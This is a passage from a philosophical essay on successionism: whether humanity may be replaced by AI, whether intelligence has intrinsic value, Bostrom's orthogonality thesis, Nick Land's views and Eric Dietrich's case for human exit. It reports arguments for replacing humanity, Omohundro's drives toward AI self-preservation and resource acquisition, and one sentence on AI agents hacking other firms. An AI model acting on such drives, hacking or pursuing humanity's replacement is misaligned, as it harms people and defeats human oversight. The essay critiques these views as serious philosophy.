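Nina Panickssery objects to even a peaceful replacement of humanity. In her post *Why I am not a successionist* (2025), she agrees with successionists that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required "biological meat-humans", but she thinks this misses the point because her opposition comes from a preference for her own kind, like her preference for her family over strangers with similar traits. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder, happier people could take their place, and she sees no reason to feel differently about humanity.

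Panickssery accepts very gradual change to the human species, in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the next, as happened on the way from apes to humans. In her counterexample, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might be more pleasant company than humans, but the chimpanzees would still have good reason to object.

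Readers disputed her claim that biology hardwired this preference. One wrote that biology had also given him a preference for hurting people who vigorously oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. This is a good objection to her argument from biology but not to the preference itself, since people who examine their love for their families usually want to keep it, which is often not true of a taste for revenge. The same reader thought we might come to love artificial successors as much as we love grandchildren, but said he would want to meet them first.

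Jaquet asks us to imagine a parent with one biological and one adopted child, and thinks it would be wrong to favour the biological child because of genes. Family ties matter mostly because people have cared for one another and taken responsibility. If so, comparing our species to a family supports loyalty to those we share our lives with. It gives less support to loyalty towards a stranger on another continent whom we know only to be human, and it might support some loyalty towards a machine that had helped to raise us.

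Strangers still seem to have some claim on us. People feel loyal to towns and countries most of whose members they will never meet, because they share institutions, a history and a future that they can damage or protect together. Humanity as a whole shares some of these things too. The loyalty this creates is weaker than love for family, but it could be enough to make people want humanity to continue.

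### Whether racists could say the same

Racists can also defend their views as loyalty to their own group, an objection that *Arguments Against Speciesism* emphasizes. Its author had looked for a defence of speciesism that neither relied on reasoning that could also justify racism or sexism nor allowed the torture of babies in some hypothetical case. He had asked others to try as well, and nobody had found one.

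Williams answers that the two attitudes work differently. Racists who had to justify themselves rarely thought "he's black" was enough. They claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and helped keep the system going. "She's a human being" doesn't depend on such false claims. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on this point against Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who thinks Williams underestimates the similarity. I think Savulescu has the stronger argument, at least here, because a racist who gave up the false claims and said only "white people are important to us" would be just as racist, though more honest.

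Loyalty to one's own does not excuse every way of helping them. A father at a burning school may save his daughter first, but he may not push another child into the fire to clear the way, or take that child's kidney when his daughter needs one. Racists enslaved and killed people and took their land, and affection for their own group could not make that acceptable. Wanting one's group to survive is different. Alexander says it would be very strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

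Loyalty to humanity can go wrong in the same way as white nationalism. White nationalists also say that they only want their people to continue, but nobody is killing or sterilising them. They object to other people's choices about where to live and whom to marry, and they could get their way only by overriding those choices. Loyalty to humanity is well justified when people use it to resist being killed, sterilised or pushed aside, but much less so when they use it to stop a neighbour from getting a brain implant or to excuse tormenting a conscious machine.

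Panickssery expects everyone to agree that each of us may prefer our own family, but she doesn't think other people should prefer hers to theirs. If machines ever have interests and attachments, then by the same reasoning they may be loyal to one another. Loyalty explains why humans may refuse to step aside, but if machines are loyal too, it doesn't show which side should prevail.

Some opponents of succession therefore add that people are entitled to keep their share of the world, and to have goals simply because they are theirs, without first proving that this is the best use of the atoms. A homeowner, for example, doesn't have to show that nobody would make better use of the kitchen. Critics reply that an AI company's founders could claim the same freedom to pursue their goals, and that an AI could claim it for the whole universe. This reply works better against a claim to do whatever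 one likes than against a claim to a share, which leaves room for others. But humans currently hold everything, so anyone who defends a human share will eventually have to say how large it should be.

### Remaining human and changing

The best-known recent defence of humanity is Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or letter on Church teaching, about safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which an earlier Pope Leo responded to the treatment of industrial workers. The new letter appeared ten days later. In a passage that Vox quotes, he says that when new forms of dehumanisation threaten human dignity, "ours is the pressing duty to remain profoundly human".

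Catholics traditionally base human dignity on the belief that God made people in his image. A strength of this view is that it gives people a status that doesn't depend on outperforming machines at anything, so a newborn baby has as much dignity as a mathematician. But people who don't share the belief have little reason to accept the conclusion, and Williams would class this view with the older ones in which humans matter to the cosmos.

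Vox reporter Sigal Samuel also objects to the Pope's response, which she reads as accepting technology that cures disease but not technology that augments the species. She doubts that this distinction can guide anyone for long. Humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed our diet, and the new diet reshaped our jaws. Samuel agrees with Williams that value is always value to someone, and adds that "we're valuable to us". But this leaves open who "we" will be in a thousand years.

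Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, wants a humanism that can cope with change. In an interview with Samuel for Vox, *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she concedes that humanists were often exceptionalists in a bad way and imagined that other living things couldn't have feelings, intelligence or moral standing. She doesn't think correcting this mistake requires treating attachment to humans as a mistake too. In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), she takes up the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that humans have no fixed nature and must keep making themselves. On this view, changing ourselves is part of being human, and handing the future to a successor would end that process rather than complete it.

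Vallor also treats contempt for humanity as a symptom. She argues that people are tired, lonely and uncertain, that their institutions and local networks of care have broken down, and that some of them mistake the resulting loss of faith in others for enlightenment. She may well be right about the cause, but explaining why people hold a view doesn't refute it, and the same is true of Kulveit's account of successionism. Her explanation also may not apply to every successionist, since some seem quite cheerful.

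Her humanism is more useful than a fixed definition because it focuses on who makes the change. A deaf woman who chooses a cochlear implant is changing her own life. If a company redesigned everyone's children to suit its software, the change might be no larger, but other people would be making it. However, her view can't set a limit on how far the changes go. Panickssery's view has the same problem, since each of a thousand generations could endorse the next even if the last would horrify the first.

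### What people would have to share

If any machines turn out to be conscious, giving up human exceptionalism would still place practical limits on how people treat them. The first would probably be that a company could no longer delete such a system or cause it distress merely for convenience. The rules wouldn't have to match those for humans, because switching off an AI that someone can restart later with its memories intact is more like anaesthetising a person than killing them.

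Even if the interests of each running copy of an AI counted for only a thousandth as much as a person's, the interests of ten billion copies would together weigh as much as those of ten million people. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) discuss this kind of worry in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on moral standing. The worry also applies to insects, since many scientists now take insect sentience seriously. If people may favour their own species, they don't have to accept every sacrifice of human interests that would produce a greater total benefit, but this loyalty would not excuse ignoring the copies' interests altogether.

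Machines could have moral status without a share in government, just as children and foreign visitors have the full protection of the law but can't vote. Giving each machine a vote would also be unworkable if a candidate could copy a million supporters overnight. But people who no longer think that humans are simply entitled to rule need other reasons for staying in charge. Some good ones are that humans have to live with the results, that nobody yet knows how to check what goals an AI has, and that a transfer of power might be impossible to reverse. All of these reasons could weaken as machines became easier to understand. Moravec's plan to deny superior machines the vote and build them to enjoy not having it would need a much better defence than he gave it.

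Machines would also compete with people for electricity, land and water. Equal consideration doesn't require a town to go without heating so that a company can start more copies of an AI, because only the townspeople already exist. Once the copies exist and have needs, the town's case is harder to make. In the discussion under Panickssery's post, one reader proposed giving everything within a billion light years to people who want ordinary lives with friends and family, and the rest to those who want a transhumanist utopia. Another replied that the first group would still be risking everything they care about to give the second a small chance of getting what it wants.

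## Whether intelligence is valuable in itself

Larry Page reportedly asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence. The question makes most sense if intelligence is valuable no matter who has it. Richard Sutton similarly told Patel that if we step aside from being human and take "the point of view of the universe", designing intelligent machines is a great transition that we should be proud of. By contrast, Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who made that phrase famous, thought that only pleasure is good in itself, so intelligence matters only for the experiences it leads to.

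Intelligence is clearly useful, but anyone who would accept humanity's replacement for the sake of intelligence alone must believe it has intrinsic value, meaning value apart from what it brings about.

### What people mean by intelligence

Sutton usually uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals. He told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence", and that an intelligent system keeps changing what it does to get more reward. This definition is useful to engineers because it covers both animals and machines, but it gives little reason to value intelligence in itself. A computer worm can be very good at spreading between machines, but people don't think the world is better for having it. Sutton also thinks that if we understood a squirrel we would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence, with language only a thin layer on top. If he is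 right and intelligence is valuable in itself, squirrels already have most of what makes human intelligence valuable, yet successionists show little interest in creating more of them.

Intelligence can also mean understanding. In the same interview, Sutton said that the problem is "to understand your world". That sounds much the same as achieving goals, but people can understand what they can't affect. An astronomer may know why a distant star is about to explode and be unable to prevent it. People who admire the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 are probably thinking of understanding too. Sutton denies that language models have real goals, so Claude isn't intelligent by his definition, but the proof is no less impressive.

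Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant use the term "rational agency" for a more demanding ability. A rational agent can ask whether a goal is worth pursuing and can drop it for a moral reason. A skilled burglar knows how to get into a house. If he hears a child crying upstairs and goes home ashamed, he is exercising rational agency, which is a different ability from his skill at breaking in.

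When successionists such as the philosopher Eric Dietrich praise human-level intelligence, they tend to be thinking of the finest things humans do with it, but tests of AI mostly measure whether a system completes a task. A high score is good evidence that the system can achieve goals, weaker evidence that it understands anything, and hardly any evidence that it would give up a goal because the goal was cruel.

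### Asking why something is good

One way to find out what has intrinsic value is to keep asking "what's good about that?" until there is no further answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) does with helping people in need. Suppose a hospital hires an unusually intelligent doctor. That is good because she will make fewer wrong diagnoses, which is good because more patients will recover, which is good because they will be out of pain and back with their families. Most people would then say that this is just good. Their final answer doesn't mention the doctor's intelligence, so here it has only instrumental value. To show that intelligence is valuable in itself, a defender needs at least one case in which intelligence is the final answer.

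G. E. Moore proposed testing whether something is valuable in itself by imagining it existing "in absolute isolation" and judging whether its existence would be good. He used this test against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good and only pain intrinsically bad. He found it absurd to say, as a hedonist must, that a world containing nothing but pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love and the enjoyment of beauty.

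Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often confuse two questions about value. One is whether people value a thing as an end or as a means, and the other is whether the thing has its value in itself or gets it from some other source. A thing we value as an end can still get its value from another source. For example, a woman may treasure her grandmother's broken watch for its own sake, since it doesn't tell the time and she doesn't keep it in order to get anything else. But an identical watch from the same factory would mean nothing to her, so the value of her grandmother's watch comes from its history. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen make a similar point in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) with a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana.

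Human intelligence might be valuable in the way the watch is. Parents are delighted by their daughter's first sentence, although a phone can produce much better ones. They would be delighted even if the sentence were useless, but they might not care about it at all if she weren't their daughter. So even if a successionist shows that people love intelligence for its own sake, it doesn't follow that intelligence would keep its value after those people were gone.

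Korsgaard goes further, defending Kant's view that ordinary things can be good as ends because rational beings take an interest in them. If every such being disappeared, so would the source of that goodness. A successionist can fairly reply that machines would take an interest in things too, but this reply works only for machines that can choose ends for reasons. The ability to reach whatever goal someone has installed wouldn't be enough.

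### Four minds alone in the universe

Suppose the universe contains only an artificial mind that makes paperclips. It has turned several planets into factories and solved engineering problems that no human could have, and it wants nothing except more paperclips. If the ability to achieve goals has intrinsic value, this universe is very valuable, though most people would consider it a waste.

They might hesitate to dismiss the science, though, since if anything in that universe seems worth having, it is probably the science. Scott Alexander points out in his essay for Astral Codex Ten that even a paperclip maker would study physics, because physics helps it build better machines.

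We can remove the factories and leave a mind that understands physics completely but feels nothing. "Feels nothing" could mean that the mind has experiences without any emotion, pleasure or pain, so it would be aware of an elegant equation but not enjoy it. David Chalmers calls such imagined beings Vulcans, after the characters in *Star Trek*, and thinks it would clearly be wrong to kill one for convenience. Or it could mean that the mind has no experiences at all and contains the equations much as a textbook does. A successionist who wants to show that intelligence is valuable without consciousness has to defend this second version, which is a lot less appealing. It is also hard to imagine, because we naturally picture what it would be like to know all that physics, and this mind would have no experience of knowing it.

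Nearly everyone thinks that a universe containing just one happy creature of little intelligence, such as a puppy rolling in snow, would be at least a little better than an empty one. The puppy has no plans beyond the next minute and doesn't know what snow is. Joy doesn't seem to need much intelligence to be good, which rules out the view that intelligence is the only thing of value.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a scenario that tests our intuitions about whether intelligence is valuable in itself. He imagines digital minds competing so fiercely that they abandon any activity that costs more than it earns, perhaps including play and friendship. Firms then split the minds into modules that each do one job, and buy any other functions they need. Eventually, this could produce what Bostrom calls a "Disneyland without children", a rich and growing economy more intricate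 than anything on Earth today but with no conscious beings in it.

Bostrom's society has plenty of variety, and it would discover and build far more than we ever have. If people who say they object to the monotony of the paperclip universe still find this society worthless, monotony wasn't their real objection.

Moore changed his mind about whether something can have value without consciousness. In 1903 he thought that a beautiful world would be better than a heap of filth even if nobody could ever see either. By 1912 he thought that nothing could be intrinsically good unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. His test can't settle the question if he himself got different results from it. It is better evidence that joy has value than that unconscious intelligence has none.

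### Brilliant minds and pointless goals

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that high intelligence doesn't automatically bring better goals, an assumption behind the paperclip maker example. His "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

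Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives an argument that doesn't require imagining strange minds. Suppose an alien credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would easily work out how to make a great many, by predicting which plan would produce the most and choosing it. We would do this thinking for the money, but a machine could do the same thinking simply because it wanted paperclips.

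Moral realists reply that there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Some compare these facts to mathematical ones and argue that a mind that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis ought to be able to work out that torture is wrong. Some add that nobody can fully grasp this and remain indifferent to it.

Bostrom answers that orthogonality could be true even if the moral realists are right. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach ends. A mind could have these skills perfectly and still lack whatever else it takes to grasp moral facts. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom says he doesn't need to disagree, because the man could still be excellent at planning and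 therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

A realist may find this answer unsatisfying, since Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out moral insight. A mind that understands everything about pain except why it matters does seem to have missed something. But if we include moral insight in the definition, we can no longer tell how intelligent a machine is by watching it solve problems. If successionists use Bostrom's narrower definition, intelligence is easy to detect but may come with terrible goals. If they use the broader one, intelligence comes with good goals, but they can't assume that the machine best at solving problems has it. Under either definition, a machine's being more intelligent than us is not enough to show that it would be a better inheritor of the Earth.

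The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim that a brilliant mind could have terrible goals, then act as if they had shown that intelligence and motives are almost unrelated in practice. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* makes the related point that even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, some may be far more natural than others. AI systems that learn from human writing might well pick up some human concerns, so orthogonality is a good reason to check their goals but a poor reason to expect them to maximize paperclips.

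### Knowledge, achievement and rational nature

The best case for the intrinsic value of intelligence starts from human lives. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that stimulates the brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are actually floating in a tank. Hedonism implies that a lifetime in the machine could be ideal. Many people are repelled by that prospect, apparently because they want to write the novel, not just feel as if they had.

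Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, defends perfectionism, a family of theories on which certain excellences, such as knowledge, achievement and moral virtue, are good whether or not anyone enjoys them. Knowledge and achievement both involve a match between a mind and the world. If you know something, your belief fits the world, and if you achieve something, the world comes to fit your goal. On his account, a person in the experience machine has neither, because her beliefs about her life are false and she never does any of the things she seems to do.

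Hurka also argues that knowledge is worth more when it applies widely and explains other facts. The number of blades of grass in a garden is an isolated fact, whereas the law of gravity holds everywhere and explains the tides, the orbits of the planets and the fall of an apple. Achievements can be ranked similarly, by how far their goals extend over time and how many smaller goals they require. On this account, a superintelligence might have more valuable knowledge than all of humanity combined.

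Using Hurka's account of achievement this way has an awkward consequence. Turning a galaxy into paperclips would take millions of years and involve an enormous hierarchy of smaller goals, so by those measures alone it would be one of the greatest achievements in history. Hurka also counts virtue as a good, which he defines as caring about things that are really good, and he counts trying to destroy good things as vice. A perfectionist can therefore say that the paperclip maker is splendid at organising but cares about the wrong thing. But this means that the value doesn't come from intelligence alone, since it depends so much on what the intelligence is for.

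In 1930, W. D. Ross gave a better argument for the value of knowledge than any thought experiment about an isolated mind. He imagined two universes whose inhabitants are equally virtuous and equally happy, but in one they understand far more about the nature and laws of the universe. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this one is better. The example is persuasive, and a hedonist can't explain it because happiness is equal in both. It also fits how people behave, since governments pay for telescopes to study galaxies that will never have any practical use. But both universes are full of conscious people. Ross showed that understanding can make their lives better, but not that it has value when nobody is there to enjoy or notice it.

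Successionists could use part of Kant's account of why minds matter. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that rational nature exists as an end in itself, and he meant this to apply to all rational beings, not only humans. If a machine could understand moral reasons and act on them, Kant's followers would have good grounds for giving it the same standing as a person.

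But Kant did not think ordinary intelligence was good without qualification. The *Groundwork* opens with the claim that only a good will is. Understanding, wit and judgement can become extremely harmful in someone whose will is bad, and a villain's coolness makes him more dangerous and more detestable. Kant also distinguished price from dignity. A thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a person cannot, because persons have dignity. On this view, machines that counted as persons would have a claim to respect, but it would be wrong to treat them as replacements for us.

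### Steven Dick and Nick Land

Other defenders of intelligence begin with the history of the universe. In 2003, Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy who later became NASA's chief historian, proposed the "intelligence principle". He suggested that improving knowledge and intelligence is the main driving force of cultural evolution, so wherever intelligence can be improved, it will be. Dick was thinking about alien civilisations, many of which could be millions of years older than ours. If the principle holds, they would have had plenty of time to move from biological brains to machines, so astronomers who look for intelligent life should expect to find something artificial.

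Even if the guess that every civilisation in the galaxy improves its intelligence when it can is right, it doesn't show that intelligence is good in itself. People also pursue money when they can get it, and no one infers that money has intrinsic value. Civilisations may improve their intelligence because it helps them get everything else they want.

Nick Land, a British philosopher who began writing about runaway technology in the 1990s, thinks this distinction between ends and means eventually breaks down. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would seek to preserve itself, acquire resources and become more efficient, because these things help with almost any goal. Land claims that these are the only real purposes. In a passage quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he writes that nature has only ever produced final values "through hypertrophy of an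 instrumental value". Curiosity, for instance, presumably helped our ancestors find food, and now some people spend their lives studying prime numbers for their own sake. Intelligence helps with every goal, so Land expects it to become a goal that outgrows all the others.

This is quite a plausible account of where values come from, but friendship and music must have come from somewhere too. If a means can grow into a real end, then people who value their friends have as good a claim as people who value intelligence. Pollack makes a similar reply, and says he is "with the monkeys" whether or not there are purposes beyond nature. If there are, Land may be wrong about what they are. If there aren't, Pollack is free to choose his own, and he might choose to love his neighbour.

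Land has another argument, which he calls the will-to-think. He imagines that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways that only a mind that had taken the pill could work out. Land thinks Gandhi must take it, because a better mind would better solve any problem he cares about, and because if he refuses on reflection, he is relying on thought to decide against thought. Land concludes that putting any other value above thinking undermines itself.

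Using intelligence to make a decision doesn't commit anyone to treating it as the highest good. Gandhi can think carefully and conclude that he cares more about not killing people than about becoming more intelligent. Nor does he have to either take the pill or refuse it for ever. He could look for a gentler way of becoming more intelligent, or first spend a few years working out which changes to his values he would consider improvements. Land is right that thinking often changes what people value, and that many of us are glad of it afterwards. That is a reason to be open to argument, but being open to argument is a much smaller commitment than taking an unknown drug.

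Land's recent defenders put more weight on competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from 2026, concedes that a superintelligent paperclip maker is possible and that superintelligence might be cold and indifferent to whether we survive, but argues that the paperclip maker would tend to lose to its rivals. It would have to keep translating the everyday idea of a paperclip into new terms as its picture of physics changed, and resist any change to itself that threatened its devotion to paperclips. A rival that simply wanted to become more capable wouldn't have to do either. One reader objected that ants have done extremely well without being clever, and that a world where programs can copy themselves using almost no resources might favour vast numbers of simple ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future and couldn't cope if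 we chose to change their environment.

A mind that can run a galaxy might need very little of its capacity to remember what a paperclip is, and a paperclip maker could pursue intelligence as hard as its rivals do, if only as a means to making paperclips. The essay also admits that a mind with a stupid goal might win early and stop anyone else from competing. But even if the essay correctly predicts which minds would survive, their survival wouldn't make them better, just as surviving a colder climate wouldn't make Huxley's lichens better than roses.

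Some people who share Land's view add that the growth of intelligence is the only process we know of that creates new values. This may be their most attractive claim, but in making it they give up the idea that intelligence is good in itself, because they are recommending intelligence for what it produces. We then have to ask whether the new values would be any good.

Land doesn't mind what happens to humans in the meantime. *Future?* (2026), a hostile article in Mind Matters, quotes the philosopher Vincent Le, who says Land finds something joyous in the prospect that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". He cares about an inhuman knowledge of reality, and thinks people can contribute to it only by getting out of the way.

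The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani began as an admirer of Land and became one of his sharpest critics. As Le (2019) recounts in *Spirit in the Crypt*, he left Land's nihilism behind for a philosophy of mind that draws heavily on Hegel. Negarestani doesn't think intelligence belongs only to humans, but he connects it with giving and responding to reasons. In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), he doesn't apologise for being rude about Land, because he thinks being polite to a position that shuts out reasons is a kind of complicity. Land ends his argument for the will-to-think by asking who is going to win. That is a strange way to end a defence of intelligence as Negarestani understands it, because a machine that overpowers everyone who disagrees with it shows its strength without resolving the disagreement.

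### Whether unconscious successors would be worth anything

Many philosophers think that value requires consciousness. Peter Singer usually illustrates this with a stone that a boy kicks along the road. The stone has no interests, because nothing that happens to it makes any difference to it, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked. On this view, an unconscious superintelligence would have no interests either. It could still be useful to conscious beings, for example by looking after whales and dogs after humans were gone, but switching it on in a universe with no conscious beings would do no good. Alexander calls the permanent loss of consciousness "maybe a total loss", though he admits that this sounds fuzzy and mystical.

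In *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), the philosopher Alexandre Erler comments on Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça's proposal to prepare artificial successors in case something like a pandemic or runaway climate change wiped us out. Erler notes that these successors might not be conscious, but that this wouldn't automatically rule out our surviving as them. If beliefs, memories and intentions are only a matter of how a system works, an unconscious machine could have yours, and on some theories of identity it would be you. If knowledge and achievement are good even without experience, your life as that machine could also go well.

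Erler doesn't find this persuasive. He imagines us being offered extra years of life as something like sleepwalkers, completely unaware of what we were doing. In those years we might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge, become superb pianists or finish an ambitious novel that no one, including us, would ever consciously read. He thinks few of us would accept. He then imagines a world of unconscious systems like the game-playing program AlphaZero, with counterparts in science and the arts, that achieve more and more in their fields with no one there to notice. He doubts that this world would have much value either.

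The sleepwalker case is an imperfect test for two reasons. Real sleepwalkers are clumsy and confused, which makes the offer sound worse than it should. It also tests whether those years would be good *for me*, and a thing could be good in itself without being good for anyone. The AlphaZero world avoids both problems but still seems rather bleak.

A person in Nozick's tank has the experience of achievement without achieving anything, while Erler's sleepwalker achieves something without experiencing it. Most people want neither, so Nozick's example is not evidence that achievement is valuable without experience. We seem to want both at once. Moore's theory of value would explain this, since he thought the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. In his example, being conscious of something beautiful is far more valuable than bare consciousness and unseen beauty added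 together.

Whether an unconscious superintelligence is more valuable than a person can depend on whether we add or multiply the values of intelligence and experience. The superintelligence might score 1,000 for intelligence and 0 for experience, and the person 10 for each. Adding the scores gives the machine 1,000 and the person 20, while multiplying them gives the machine 0 and the person 100. The numbers are invented and nobody knows the real formula, but people who assume that a vastly intelligent machine must be vastly valuable are adding the two values without having argued for it.

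The view that only experience counts also faces difficulties. The philosopher Roger Crisp imagines a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, and that of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure, like floating in a warm bath, but can live as long as the soul likes. Suppose each year of Haydn's life contains 100 units of pleasure and each year of the oyster's contains a hundredth of a unit. Haydn ends up with 7,700 units, and the oyster overtakes him after 770,000 years. Yet hardly anyone would choose the oyster, however long it lived. This suggests that understanding and creativity add something that pleasure can't replace. Someone can accept this and still think that they add it only to the lives of conscious beings, and that view seems to fit all these cases best.

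Erler concludes that if people are going to prepare successors at all, they have much stronger reasons to prepare conscious ones, which even a successionist could accept. This makes it important to find out how anyone could tell whether a machine is conscious.

### How much intelligence could justify

Even if intelligence has some intrinsic value, with or without consciousness, it doesn't follow that more is always better. Most good things seem to matter less as we get more of them, and there is no obvious reason why intelligence should be different. If one person's understanding is worth 1 unit and every doubling adds another unit, then a mind that understands a thousand times as much is worth about 11 units, since a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Replacing a hundred people with one such mind would then greatly reduce what the successionist values. A successionist could make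 up the loss by building more minds, but that is an argument for having many minds, and they could be people.

Even if intelligence were valuable in itself, we would still have to weigh it against other goods. The philosopher William Frankena drew up one of the longest lists of things that people have considered good in themselves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces. It includes life, consciousness, health, happiness, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, self-expression and adventure. It also includes truth, knowledge, understanding and wisdom, but not intelligence as such. Frankena may have thought those entries covered it. A future with far more understanding than the present but no friendship or beauty might well be worse.

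Even if a more intelligent future would be better overall, it could still be wrong to kill people to bring it about. Hurka explains that many philosophers recognise duties that limit what we may do for a good result. They think it is wrong to kill one innocent person even to save five others. Some explain this by saying that if life is valuable, we have a duty to preserve it and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. The same could apply to knowledge. A university ought to look after its library, but it may not kill an employee to save the manuscripts.

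Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reject such limits. But they have to count every result, including the fear and pain of the people who die and all the good years those people would have had. They would need to show that the gain in intelligence outweighs all these losses, and the claim that intelligence has some intrinsic value is far from enough to show that.

We also don't let intelligence decide whose life matters more among humans. A brilliant physicist who needs a heart transplant has no claim on the heart of a healthy but less intelligent person. If greater intelligence gave one being the right to take another's life or place, clever people would always have had that right over everyone else. By the same principle, more intelligent machines could have the right to replace the machines that replaced us.

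## Arguments for a duty to replace humanity

Two philosophers argue that humans should replace themselves with beings that are better in ways other than intelligence. Eric Dietrich thinks machines could be more moral than we are, and Derek Shiller thinks they could have better lives.

### Dietrich's argument from human vice

In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, Dietrich begins with the fact that people can become more moral. A child may enjoy pulling the wings off flies and later realise that it is cruel. Countries that embraced slavery came to see that it was wrong. Dietrich calls the crucial step in this learning the "Copernican turn". Someone who makes this turn realises that he isn't the centre of the universe, that other people have hopes and fears like his own, and that since he matters, they matter too.

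Dietrich thinks we have a duty to become more moral, because we still do horrible things to one another and to animals every day. Nobody has a similar duty to get better at mathematics or music. But he doubts that we can become much more moral. Evolution gave us strong preferences for our relatives, for our own group and for mating, and he blames these for child abuse, racism and rape. We could build machines without that evolutionary history. He grants that art and science are worth keeping and once justified our existence, but machines could carry them on. He concludes that we should build the machines and "exit, stage left", though he doesn't explain how humanity would do this.

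In *After The Humans Are Gone*, a magazine article from 2007, Dietrich adds the harm we do to other species to his argument. He cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species will be extinct in a century if people keep destroying the natural world at the current rate. This damage is serious, but people could reduce it by farming less land and protecting forests. The damage is a reason for human extinction only if we can't change our behaviour enough, so Dietrich's whole argument depends on how close we are to our moral limit.

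### How far evolution limits us

Dietrich's evidence for the limit is weaker than he suggests. He writes that the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed is whether the child has a stepfather. He compares this with langurs, monkeys whose new dominant males kill the infants that their predecessors fathered. But a crime can be rare even when its best predictor is present, and if evolution gave stepfathers an urge to kill, nearly all of them resist it. Suppose stepfathers killed 100 of every million stepchildren, and genetic fathers killed one of every million children. Stepfathers would kill at 100 times the rate of genetic fathers, yet they would not kill the other 999,900 stepchildren.

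Dietrich concludes that rape is either an adaptation for mating or a by-product of such adaptations, and that either way it is part of the human blueprint. Being a by-product would do little to show this, since reading is also a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and whole societies have lived without it. Dietrich also relies on the claim that most victims are young women in or near their most fertile years. But rapists also attack children, men and old women, which a theory about fathering children explains badly.

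He admits that accidents of history decide which groups a racist hates. In 2001 the psychologists Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides showed people photographs of players from two rival, racially mixed basketball teams, along with remarks each player had supposedly made. The participants then had to remember who had said what. When nothing in the photographs marked the teams, people often confused players of the same race. When the players wore team colours, people confused teammates more often and paid less attention to race. We may have evolved to look for allies and rivals, but seeing team colours for a few minutes seems to be enough to change who we think they are.

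The rate at which people kill one another has changed much more. Historians estimate that western Europe had roughly 20 to 40 murders per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages. It now has about one. Genes are very unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain the drop, so courts, police and customs presumably caused most of it. This doesn't prove that we can become as good as Dietrich wants, but it suggests that our behaviour can improve a great deal while our inherited capacity for violence stays the same. Dietrich thinks that moral education will either fail or require draconian measures, but it is inconsistent to object to draconian measures while recommending extinction.

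### Whether the machines would care

Dietrich thinks intelligence can exist without sympathy, since there are plenty of intelligent evil people. But he argues that a machine with human-level intelligence will almost certainly be conscious, because we are machines made of meat and are both intelligent and conscious. This doesn't follow, because two traits can occur together in one kind of thing and not in another, just as birds fly and have feathers but aeroplanes fly without them.

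His account of sympathy is circular. He first says that making the Copernican turn requires sympathy as well as reason, and later that making the turn produces sympathy. Engineers would then have to build sympathy into a machine before it could make the turn. Without sympathy, a machine might learn all about people's hopes and fears and use that knowledge to con them.

Lacking an evolutionary past may not make machines more moral than humans. Dietrich accepts that evolution also made us moral, and human sympathy probably began with the same attachments to family and group that he blames for our vices. A machine without those attachments might lack our virtues too. Machines can also behave badly without our evolutionary past, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked other firms in July 2026.

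Dietrich spends more time on another objection, that machines brought up on pure science would feel no awe and so would create no art or science. They would hear thunder as a shock wave, never as Thor's hammer. He replies that old philosophical problems, such as why consciousness is so hard to explain, would still make them wonder. This is a decent answer, but humans wonder about the same problems, so it gives no reason to replace humanity.

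Even if machines were much kinder than people, Dietrich would need another argument for our extinction, because kind machines could protect children and forests from us and perhaps help us behave better. He says our existence would by then be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental". But machines that had completed the Copernican turn would think that other beings' hopes matter, including the hopes of people who want grandchildren.

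### Shiller's argument from better lives

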